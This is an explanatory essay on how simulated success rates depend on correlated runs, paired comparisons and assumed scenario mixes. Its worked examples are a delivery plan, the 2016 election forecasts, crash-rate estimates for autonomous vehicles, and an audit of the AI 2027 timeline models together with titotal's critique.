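All these formulas assume independent runs. An assistant could reach 1,000 runs by writing 20 scenarios and running each with 50 seeds. The 50 runs of one scenario share the same snow, closed bridge and missing driver, and the seeds change only the details. If one of these runs fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. Suppose it is 0.3. Each run then overlaps with the 49 others from its scenario, and each overlap adds 0.3 of a run's variance to the total. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

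design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7

The 1,000 runs carry as much information as about 64 independent ones (1,000 / 15.7). The standard error rises from 1.06 to 4.2 points, and the margin from about 2 points to about 8. Even with a million seeds per scenario, the margin would still be about 8 points, whereas 1,000 different scenarios with one seed each would bring it back to about 2.

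The correlation to use depends on the case. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for students grouped by teaching site. At 0.05, the 1,000 delivery runs would be worth about 290 independent runs. Repeated runs of AI agents can be much more alike. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 across three tasks. The correlation for a particular plan can be estimated from the log, but only roughly with 20 scenarios.

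Ignoring the grouping can make a success rate look much more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, generated results for 20 artificial tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while allowing for the grouping gave 7.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar ratio in real data from a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, where the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Physical trials can have the same problem. In one part of Zhan and colleagues' study, six of eight sessions produced the same sequence of twelve results, so the 96 trials gave much less information than 96 independent trials would have.

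The wider margin applies if the 20 scenarios represent the many other days on which the company will use the plan. If they were the only 20 days that could ever occur, the choice of scenarios would add no uncertainty, and the margin would be about 1.7 points. NIST's *New Report* (2026) draws this distinction for tests of AI models, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the larger population the questions came from. A delivery company will nearly always want an estimate for the larger population of days, because it will use the plan on days that are not among the 20 scenarios.

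### Comparing two plans on the same scenarios

Suppose the assistant offers a second plan that succeeds in 890 of 1,000 runs, against 870 for the first. If each plan had its own random set of 1,000 scenarios, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) = 1.45 points

and the margin about 2.8 points. A two-point lead could easily be luck, since the second plan may have drawn easier days. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to judging two students by exams from different years.

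Now suppose that both plans faced the same 1,000 scenarios, with these results.

| | Second plan succeeds | Second plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| First plan succeeds | 855 | 15 |
| First plan fails | 35 | 95 |

In 950 scenarios the plans did equally well or equally badly, and those scenarios cannot favour either plan. The comparison rests on the 50 where they differed, which the second plan won by 35 to 15. The standard error of the difference is now

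√((0.050 − 0.020²) / 1,000) = 0.70 points

where 0.050 is the share of scenarios on which the plans differed and 0.020 is the second plan's lead. The margin falls to 1.4 points, so the lead is probably real. McNemar's test, which asks how often a fair coin would split 50 tosses at least this unevenly, gives less than 1%.

Pairing helps because the two plans' results are correlated. As Miller shows, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, and the covariance is large when both plans do worse on the same days. Averaging repeated runs helps further. Wang calculated that on a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models that each answer about half the questions correctly must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing. With pairing, 8 points are enough, and with both pairing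 and repeated answers, 2 to 4 are enough.

Even a paired comparison can be very noisy when there are few scenarios or the agent is erratic. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes running an unchanged agent twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. The average success rate did not change, but the interval for the difference extended about seven points in each direction, and the researchers treated differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

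Giving the simulations of two delivery plans the same seed may not make their days match. If the second plan has an extra lorry, the program may draw a random number for that lorry's breakdowns, and every later draw, including those for traffic, will then differ between the two plans. Programmers prevent this by giving weather, traffic and breakdowns separate streams of random numbers, so that both simulations have the same snow at the same hour.

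## How the assumed mix of scenarios sets the result

Separate random streams can give two plans the same snow at the same hour, but somebody still has to decide how often it snows. The delivery plan's 87% assumes 70% calm, 25% disrupted and 5% severe days. With w for the share of each kind of day and r for the plan's success rate on such days, the weighted sum is

success rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

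With the simulated rates of 96%, 74% and 26%, other shares give other results.

| Calm | Disrupted | Severe | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 87.0% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 77.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 73.2% |

The plan, the roads and the simulator are the same in every row. Moving one percentage point of days from calm to severe lowers the success rate by 0.7 points. Two depots with different winters could use the same 1,000 runs and correctly report different success rates.

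### Reweighting existing runs

Trying another mix does not take new simulations. Each run gets a weight v, which is the probability of its scenario in the new mix divided by its probability in the old one. The success rate is then

reweighted rate = (v₁I₁ + v₂I₂ + … + vₙIₙ) / n

where I is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To move from the first mix in the table to the second, calm runs get a weight of 50/70, or about 0.71, disrupted runs get 35/25, or 1.4, and severe runs get 15/5, or 3. The 672 calm successes then count as 480, the 185 disrupted ones as 259 and the 13 severe ones as 39, which makes 778 out of 1,000.

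Reweighting costs precision, because a few runs now carry much of the result. The effective sample size is a rough measure of the loss:

effective sample size = (v₁ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + … + vₙ²)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. It falls to about 770 for the 50/35/15 mix and about 600 for the 40/40/20 mix. At 600, the margin of error on the lowest rate in the table is about 3.5 points instead of 2.1. If every day were severe, the effective sample size would be 50, the number of severe runs in the batch.

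The formula does not work for scenarios that the old mix left out. Their old probability is zero, so there are no runs to reweight.

### Bounds when the shares are unknown

If nothing is known about the shares, the success rate could be anywhere between those of the worst and the best kind of day, here 26% and 96%. Usually the range can be narrowed. Suppose the dispatcher is confident that severe days make up 5–15% of the total and disrupted days 20–35%. The success rate is then lowest, at 77.8%, when both shares are at their upper limits (50/35/15), and highest, at 88.1%, when both are at their lower limits (75/20/5).

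The distance between the assumed mix and the true one also limits the error in the success rate. This distance, called the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Between 70/25/5 and 50/35/15, it is half of 20 + 10 + 10, or 20 points. The error cannot exceed this distance multiplied by the gap in success rate between the best and worst kinds of day, so here it is at most 0.20 × 70 = 14 points. The actual change was 9.2 points.

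These bounds assume that every real day resembles one of the simulated kinds. If a share u of days resembles none of them, and r is the success rate on the rest, the real rate lies between

(1 − u) × r and (1 − u) × r + u

If a tenth of days are unfamiliar and the plan succeeds on 87% of the others, its overall success rate is between 78.3%, if it fails on every unfamiliar day, and 88.3%, if it succeeds on all of them. Unfamiliar days can lower a high success rate more than they can raise it, here by up to 8.7 points compared with 1.3. Leaving them out of the calculation assumes that the plan works as well on them as on the other days.

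### Failures that come together

A scenario mix also includes assumptions about which problems occur together. Suppose a plan needs at least one of three suppliers to deliver, and each fails on 10% of days. If the failures are independent, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of days, and the plan succeeds on 99.9% of days. If all three depend on the same port and always fail together, the plan succeeds on 90% of days.

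In an intermediate case, a strike might stop all three suppliers on 5% of days, with each failing independently on about another 5%. The plan then succeeds on about 95% of days. Each supplier has a 10% failure rate in all these cases, so finding out which case applies requires comparing the days on which the suppliers failed.

Dependence between failures can raise a plan's success rate. If the plan needs all three suppliers, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time when failures are independent, and 90% of the time when they always coincide. A simulator that wrongly treats failures as independent therefore overstates the success rate of plans with backups and understates that of plans in which everything has to go right.

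The delivery simulator could make this mistake by drawing breakdowns, absent drivers and traffic jams separately, even though snow causes all of them. Sorting days into calm, disrupted and severe partly solves the problem if the program makes every kind of trouble more likely on a severe day.

### The 2016 presidential forecasts

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters who read the polls in much the same way published very different probabilities. Quanta Magazine's *Why (Almost) Everyone Was Wrong* (2016) compared Nate Silver's FiveThirtyEight with Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium. Both had Hillary Clinton about three points ahead nationally, but FiveThirtyEight put her chance of winning in the low 70s and the Consortium put it at more than 99%. Two more forecasters published their figures in post-mortems, Votamatic in *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*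 and HuffPost in an article on its site.

| Forecaster | Clinton's chance of winning | Electoral votes expected for Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | about 71% | 302 |
| Votamatic | about 88% | 323 |
| HuffPost | 98% | 323 |
| Princeton Election Consortium | 99% | 307 |

Clinton needed 270 electoral votes to win. The forecaster who expected her to get the fewest also gave her the lowest chance of winning, but otherwise the table shows little relation between expected votes and probability. HuffPost and Votamatic expected the same total, but their probabilities differed by ten points.

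Most of the disagreement came from one assumption, the size of the error that all the polls might share. Two days before the vote, Sam Wang (2016) explained his calculation in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* He found that the polls would all have to move 2.6 points towards Trump to produce a tie, so Clinton's chance was the probability that the error against her would be smaller than that. To calculate it, he assumed a typical size for the shared error and used a t-distribution, which allows for more extreme errors than the usual bell curve. A typical error of 0.8 points gives Clinton a 98% chance. An error of 1.1 points, which he conceded was more reasonable, gives 95%. An error of 5 points gives 68%, close to FiveThirtyEight's figure at the time.

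Wang considered an error of 5 points unprecedented. His polling snapshot had missed by an average of only 0.6 points over the previous six presidential elections. But six elections provide very little evidence about rare events. By the calculation for runs without a failure, six elections without a large miss are compatible with a large-miss rate of up to 39%.

In 2016 the polls missed badly, nearly always in the same direction. According to Votamatic, Trump's margin across the states was on average five points better than the polls had indicated. He won Florida, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, where Clinton had led in the polling averages. If he had a 25% chance in each of those five states, he would win all five about once in 1,000 elections if the states were independent, but once in four elections if they moved together.

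The day after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five, and that this explained the gap between his 99% and other forecasters' lower figures. HuffPost's forecaster also conceded that Silver had been right about the danger of polling errors that all run one way. Votamatic similarly attributed FiveThirtyEight's figure to a model that assumed the polls were less reliable, which pulled Clinton's chance towards 50%.

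The direction of the polling errors is better evidence against the 99% forecasts than Trump's victory, which alone would not prove them wrong, since unlikely things happen. Independent errors would have favoured Clinton in some states and Trump in others, and more polling would have averaged them out, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the polls share. When Votamatic's forecaster removed the two firms that had supplied 29% of the state polls, the forecast hardly changed, because the other polls were wrong in the same way.

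Nautilus' *The devil in the data* illustrates the role of the shared error with an imaginary state where Clinton leads by about 3.5 points. One model gives her a 70% chance and the other 99%, which match bell curves with standard deviations of about 6.7 and 1.5 points. If the polls turn out to be four points off, as they were in Michigan, the first model's figure falls to 47% and the second's to 37%. The second model's figure changes far more, although nothing about the polls had shown that it was more sensitive to such an error.

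Later forecasters have explicitly modelled the dependence between states. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out that a candidate who beats expectations in North Dakota will probably do so in South Dakota too. They also cite research in which state polls missed the result by about twice their stated margin of error. They argue that a forecaster who leaves out a source of information is still making an assumption about it.

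How strongly the states move together is itself a choice. The model that Gelman and others developed with *The Economist* blends two tables of correlations. One makes demographically similar states move together, and the other gives every pair of states the same correlation:

correlation = ¾ × demographic table + ¼ × uniform table

In *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2025) call the ¾ a heuristic that the forecasters chose, and say that nobody had systematically validated this way of setting the correlations. When they tested the model on 2016 data, they found that apparently harmless choices in preparing the data could make it handle polling errors differently depending on which party the errors favoured. Their method reuses earlier computations to show what the forecast would be under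 other settings, so forecasters can test such choices during a campaign.

### How driving simulations choose their scenarios

Developers of self-driving software have to choose which mix of scenarios to simulate, and crashes are very rare in ordinary traffic. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. A simulation of ordinary traffic would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so many testers look for dangerous situations in other scenarios. The meaning of their failure rates depends on which scenarios they choose.

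Some studies base their mix of scenarios on real crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned ordinary recorded traffic into more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios. It used US government statistics to set how often each type of crash appears, and measured the remaining mismatch partly by total variation distance. The resulting mix of crashes is realistic, but it doesn't show how many safe miles lie between crashes.

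Other studies search for failures deliberately. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, began with 143 Chinese crashes and concentrated on rear-end collisions, the most common type. Combining different values for the two cars' speeds, the distance between them and the front car's braking gave 60,480 scenarios. An algorithm then searched these for situations that were dangerous for Baidu's Apollo driving software, moving from each scenario to variations of it. It found 84% of the dangerous scenarios. That figure measures how thorough the search was, not the chance of danger on the road. The remaining 16% is the share of dangerous scenarios the search missed, not a safety score.

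Tests of particular skills have the same limitation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competency test that works like a driving exam. For a car cutting into the lane, the testers calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake, leave out trivial and impossible cases, and test the difficult ones more densely. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that they do not sample situations by how often they occur and do not estimate a crash rate from this test.

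*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. The system passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. That rate can't be assumed to hold in a real city, where many such pedestrians would cross at a comfortable distance from the car.

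### Getting a crash rate per mile

A rate per mile requires scenarios that occur as often in the simulation as on the road, or a known correction for the difference. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach by simulating continuous traffic with a model of human driving based on real data. The crash rate is then the number of crashes divided by the miles driven.

Researchers make dangerous behaviour by other drivers more frequent so that they don't have to wait for rare events, then correct for this by reweighting. Liu and colleagues use the same formula as for the delivery runs, with crashes in place of successes. Each test drive counts in proportion to its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If a driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 opportunities and the program makes it happen once in ten, a crash that follows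 counts as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues report that this speeds up the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

In about 3,500 simulated drives around a test route, Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The continuous traffic also exposed faults that a fixed list of scenarios could easily miss. In one small roundabout, the software got stuck while replanning its path, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the testers reported it.

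Crash-derived scenarios could give a crash rate per mile only if we also knew how often each type of situation arises. For example, if a dangerous situation arises once every 100,000 miles and the automated car crashes in 20% of such situations, that situation contributes two crashes per million miles. The sum over all situations would still omit crashes that human drivers rarely cause, such as those after an automated car stops for no reason.

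### Matching simulated crashes to real ones

Even a good model of normal driving may produce the wrong number or mix of crashes. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, crashes arise from human error. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The designers adjust the probability of each error until the simulated crash types match real statistics.

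They assume that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Let A be the number of crashes of one type that an error currently causes, and I the factor by which the designers scale that error. The expected number of crashes of that type is

A₁I₁ + A₂I₂ + …

and a program finds the factors that bring these totals as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose inattention causes 8 rear-end crashes and 4 side-on crashes, and misjudged gaps cause 4 rear-end and 8 side-on. The simulator then has 12 of each, while real roads have 13 rear-end and 11 side-on. Raising inattention by 25% and lowering misjudged gaps by 25% gives exactly those numbers. Because the proportionality holds only for small changes, the designers keep each factor between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

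After the designers tuned the simulator to reproduce real crash statistics, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real Michigan data. Because of that tuning, the close match shows only that the simulator reproduces crash rates for human drivers. It doesn't show whether simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car.

The rate also applies only to the mix of miles driven. Autoware drove an urban route by day, in sunny or cloudy weather, at speeds up to 30 mph, and received perfect information about the surrounding traffic, so the result doesn't cover snow or darkness. The comparison with people also depends on which human crash rate is used. In 2025, Sun and colleagues reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles for Autoware, about 2,000 times a human rate of 1.86 per million. The later assessment halved that multiple to about 1,000,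 more because it used a higher human rate than because Autoware's own rate changed. The gap is so large that both comparisons lead to the same conclusion, but for a system about as safe as people, the choice of human rate could determine whether it was judged safer or less safe than they are.

### Ranking plans without probabilities

Sometimes nobody can justify a particular mix of scenarios. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for these cases, such as planning a region's water supply decades ahead. Analysts test each plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, spread across the plausible range of every uncertain input, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They may also rank the plans by the fraction of futures in which each meets its target. On this view, a success rate of 80% indicates only how wide a range of conditions the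 plan can cope with, not an 80% chance of success.

Suppose the delivery company is also considering a cautious plan, which takes a longer but safer road.

| | Calm | Disrupted | Severe | 70/25/5 mix | 50/35/15 mix | Each kind counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 96% | 74% | 26% | 87.0% | 77.8% | 65.3% |
| Cautious plan | 92% | 76% | 50% | 85.9% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

Counting each kind of day equally puts the cautious plan well ahead. But equal counting is itself a weighting, and an odd one, because it treats a third of all days as severe. The result also depends on how the kinds of day are divided. Splitting severe days into snow, floods and strikes, with the same success rates for each, lowers the original plan's score to 50%. Splitting calm days into ten kinds by temperature instead puts the original plan ahead, 88% to 87%.

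The assumed mix also affects the success rate when scenarios cover a continuous range instead of a list. Suppose a 60 km journey takes between one and three hours, so its average speed is between 20 and 60 km/h. The plan works if the journey takes at most an hour and a half, which requires an average speed of at least 40 km/h. The plan succeeds in half of the scenarios if they are spaced evenly by speed, but in a quarter if they are spaced evenly by travel time, even though both sets cover the same range of journeys.

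The objection is right about the fraction, but analysts can make better use of the runs through robust decision making. They can ask at the end how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the decision, instead of assuming probabilities at the start. If disrupted days stay at 25%, the cautious plan is better once severe days exceed about 9% of the total, so the manager only needs to know whether their share is above or below that threshold. If one plan did at least as well as the other on every kind of day, it would be at least as good under any mix, and nobody would need to estimate the shares.

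### Stress-testing the weights

A reader who has the results for each kind of scenario can test the assumed mix in six steps.

1. List the success rate, number of runs and assumed share for each kind of day, and find out where the shares came from. A delivery company can count the days in its own records. It should keep the years separate, because severe days cluster in hard winters and an average over ten years hides them. For a question without such records, as in the AI 2027 simulations of when AI will surpass human experts, the shares have to come from judgement.

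2. Reweight the runs to every mix that an informed person would defend, including the worst year on record. Calculate the effective sample size each time. If it is small, simulate more of the days that now matter most.

3. Find the mix at which the decision would change. If the company needs a success rate of 80%, the original plan only just achieves it with 60% calm, 25% disrupted and 15% severe days. The dispatcher may find it easier to say whether 15% is plausible than to name the right share.

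4. Set aside a share for days that resemble no simulated scenario. Past records give a rough idea of its size: count the days that would have fitted none of the categories. With a tenth of days set aside and the rest split 50/35/15, the original plan's range is 70% to 80%.

5. Make the inputs fail together. Link breakdowns, absences and traffic so that they tend to strike on the same days, but keep the overall frequency of each one unchanged. This usually takes new runs, since a batch with independent failures contains few days on which everything goes wrong. If the success rate changes a lot, look for evidence of how often the failures have coincided in the past.

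6. Print the range beside the single figure, with the assumption that moves it most. For the original plan, that could be "87% if one day in 20 is severe, 78% if bad days are as common as in the worst recent winter".

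## A worked audit: the AI 2027 timeline simulations

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The story came with simulations of when AI might replace programmers. The forecasters chose most of the inputs by judgement, but they published the code, so outsiders could audit it.

### How the simulation worked

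*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It measured progress by time horizon. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR had measured an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025.

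The simpler of their two models extends this trend into the future. In each run, the program drew a value for every uncertain quantity and calculated when the horizon would be long enough. Lifland used these settings.

| Quantity | Middle value | Range covering 80% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | none |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
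| Time the first doubling takes | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The program also chose the type of growth at random for each run. In 45% of runs every doubling took equally long, in 45% each took 10% less time than the one before, and in 10% each took 10% more. Simulated AI also sped up AI research as it improved, which made all the dates earlier.

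Each set of draws is a scenario, and the reported probability for a date is the share of runs in which superhuman coders arrive by that date. Lifland's median was August 2027. Jurkovic, who required a horizon of only 1.5 months, also got a median in 2027. In the more complex model, Jurkovic's settings gave 2027, Lifland's gave 2028, and those of three professional forecasters gave 2032. More runs would not have brought these dates together, since Lifland estimated that using only 5,000 runs made the results imprecise by a month or two.

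### A growth curve with a fixed end

The runs with shrinking doublings attracted the most criticism. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.65. The time for n doublings is a geometric series:

time = 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … + 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying the series by 0.9 and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except 4.5 − 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ. What remains is a tenth of the total, so

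time = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in January 2029, 45 months after April 2025.

The limit makes the required horizon much less important, as the table shows for the two forecasters' middle values. The table leaves out the speed-up of research and the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and it counts a year of work as 2,000 hours.

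| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time if doublings stay equal | Time if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (240 hours) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Requiring a horizon about 80 times longer adds more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but only eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. Although the two forecasters disagreed widely about what a superhuman coder must be able to do, their disagreement hardly affected the date in these runs.

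The 10% reduction matters far more. The limit is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so it is 90 months with a 5% reduction and 30 months with a 15% reduction. Reaching the ten-year horizon then takes 51 or 28 months, instead of the 37 months it takes with a 10% reduction.

### The critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Lifland and Jurkovic had given no equation for the curve, so titotal derived one:

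horizon after t months = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

After 45 months the term in brackets is negative, and the formula gives complex numbers. The curve might still be a good approximation over a shorter period, as titotal acknowledged, but a curve with such odd properties needs strong evidence, and titotal found little. Lifland and Jurkovic had not explained why they chose 10%, and every run with shrinking doublings used that figure. Every run also started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurement had clear error bars.

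A Reddit user changed the program's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, an AI needs about 36 more doublings to reach the same goal than it does from 15 minutes. These extra doublings would take 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each, but they add only eight months to the 37 in the table if each doubling is shorter than the last. The runs with shrinking doublings therefore probably produced the early peak, while the other runs made the median much later.

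Running the model backwards exposed another fault. The program assumed AI made software research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it about 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. For 2022, titotal calculated a factor of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing research down.

The more complex model was no better supported, in titotal's view. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best human experts on it, but the simulation code did not use the curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates by judgement, then added months for further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Those obstacles concern technology that does not exist yet, so nobody could check the estimates.

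Finally, titotal drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible reason for trusting some points over others. The curves reached Lifland's standard for a superhuman coder at dates from 2026 to 2035, except for one that levelled off before reaching it. METR had measured only 11 models, too few to choose between such curves. In a separate comparison, two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

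### What the forecasters conceded and maintained

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and answered at length in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The impossible factor for 2022 came from a bug. Halfway to superhuman coders, the program multiplied the speed of research by

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, the gain due to AI:

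1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Correcting this moved the median back by about nine months. It also made the curve with shrinking doubling times fit past data better. The forecasters called this partly luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

The forecasters also conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point, and that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted progress did not come from the simulation. Someone who had checked only that the code ran would have missed this discrepancy. The graph's caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling instead of 10%, and the curve also had a bug. The forecasters pointed out that the graph showed faster progress in 2025 than the simulation did, so comparing new results with the graph had understated their case.

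They held their position on the main dispute and now put the chance of shrinking doublings above 45%. They argued that an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. They also expected skills such as planning and correcting mistakes to carry over from one long task to another, which would make later doublings easier.

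These arguments support acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it had begun at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland compared the difficulty of going from one hour to four hours with that of going from one week to four weeks, then compared the week step with going from one year to four years. He made these judgments without looking at what they would imply. The first comparison implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling and the second about 30%, so by his own estimates the 10% rate was too high at short horizons and too low at long ones.

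The forecasters had a better answer to the nanosecond test. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a much shorter horizon should also start with much slower doublings. If the 10% rule is extended backwards from 15 minutes, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take more than 150 years. The Reddit user had changed one input without changing another that depends on it. But the program didn't link the two inputs, and the answer doesn't justify the 10% figure.

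The forecasters expected that adding the missing uncertainty about the starting horizon would make little difference. The arithmetic supports this, since halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling. In a May 2025 update, Lifland had already let the 10% vary between runs, and the median moved by only about a month. A range around 10% produces both earlier and later dates, which largely cancel in the median. A different central value would have moved the median much more.

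With all the corrections, including those in the May update, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The share of runs with superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

### The replacement model

*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes the new model that the forecasters released at the end of 2025. The model still extends METR's trend, but it ties each doubling to growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, instead of to the calendar. A setting called the doubling difficulty growth factor determines how the required increase in effective compute changes from one doubling to the next. At 1, every doubling needs the same increase. Lifland's middle value was 0.92, so each doubling needs an increase 8% smaller than the last.

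The series again has a finite total whenever the factor is below 1. At 0.92, all the doublings together need 12.5 times as much growth as the first, while at 1 they need an unlimited amount. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, reports that changing this factor alone could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

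Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, ran the new model with every doubling taking the same time and his other settings unchanged. The simulated arrival of automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster trend of recent models, a doubling about every four months, it moved to 2030. Steady growth at the recent pace therefore gave nearly the same date as accelerating growth from a slower start, so an accurate date would not show which assumption was right.

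### METR's simpler model

Kwa doubted that anyone could measure the doubling factor well enough, and built a model without time horizons. It has 8 parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Model. Let f be the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, L the human workforce, C the computing power and S the efficiency of the software. People work only on the remaining tasks, and research output is

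R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

If AI does half the tasks, the same people can put twice as much effort into each of the others. At 99%, they can put in 100 times as much. Research then improves the software at the rate

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

where a larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly. Better software and more computing power raise f along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

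Kwa drew the parameters from assumed ranges, as Lifland and Jurkovic had. In the median run, AI became able to do 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. He then fixed one parameter at a time, kept drawing the others at random, and recorded how the median year changed. It changed most with β and with how quickly AI takes over more tasks as it improves. Even with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median was 2034. Slow automation alone would delay the median to 2036 only if AI had to become more than 37 times as efficient to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%.

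This answers part of titotal's critique, because early dates no longer depend on a curve that reaches infinity. But the sensitivity analysis covers only the ranges Kwa chose, which he called "basically educated guesses" and drew partly from other forecasting models. The new model's agreement with the old one is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Kwa also could not test the new model against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

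### New evidence or new assumptions

Forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, for different reasons. The milestones differ between rows, so the dates are not one continuous series.

| Change | Milestone | Before | After | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 update | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | February 2029 | Model structure |
| Bug fix | Superhuman coder | February 2029 | November 2029 | Coding error |
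| December 2025 model, middle settings | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly model structure |
| Early 2026 update, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New evidence |
| November 2026 update | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Even odds before 2029, at the earliest | Likely in 2027 | New evidence |

The largest change in May 2025 was to account for software improvements getting harder to find, which added 13 months. About two years of the five-year shift in December came from a smaller boost from AI doing research. The boost was smaller partly because the new model also allowed for software improvements getting harder to find, and partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before superhuman coders arrived. The old bug explains about half of the reduction in that assumed speed-up. Assuming slower growth in computing power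 and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year came from revised settings. Only 0.6 years of it, about an eighth of the whole shift, came from new measurements of AI, which showed that time horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

In 2026 the forecasters were reacting to events. They said coding agents had improved faster than they expected over three to five months (gentic.news, *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*). The main evidence in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. All the forecasters who wrote the update now thought AI that can replace the best AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI would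 beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

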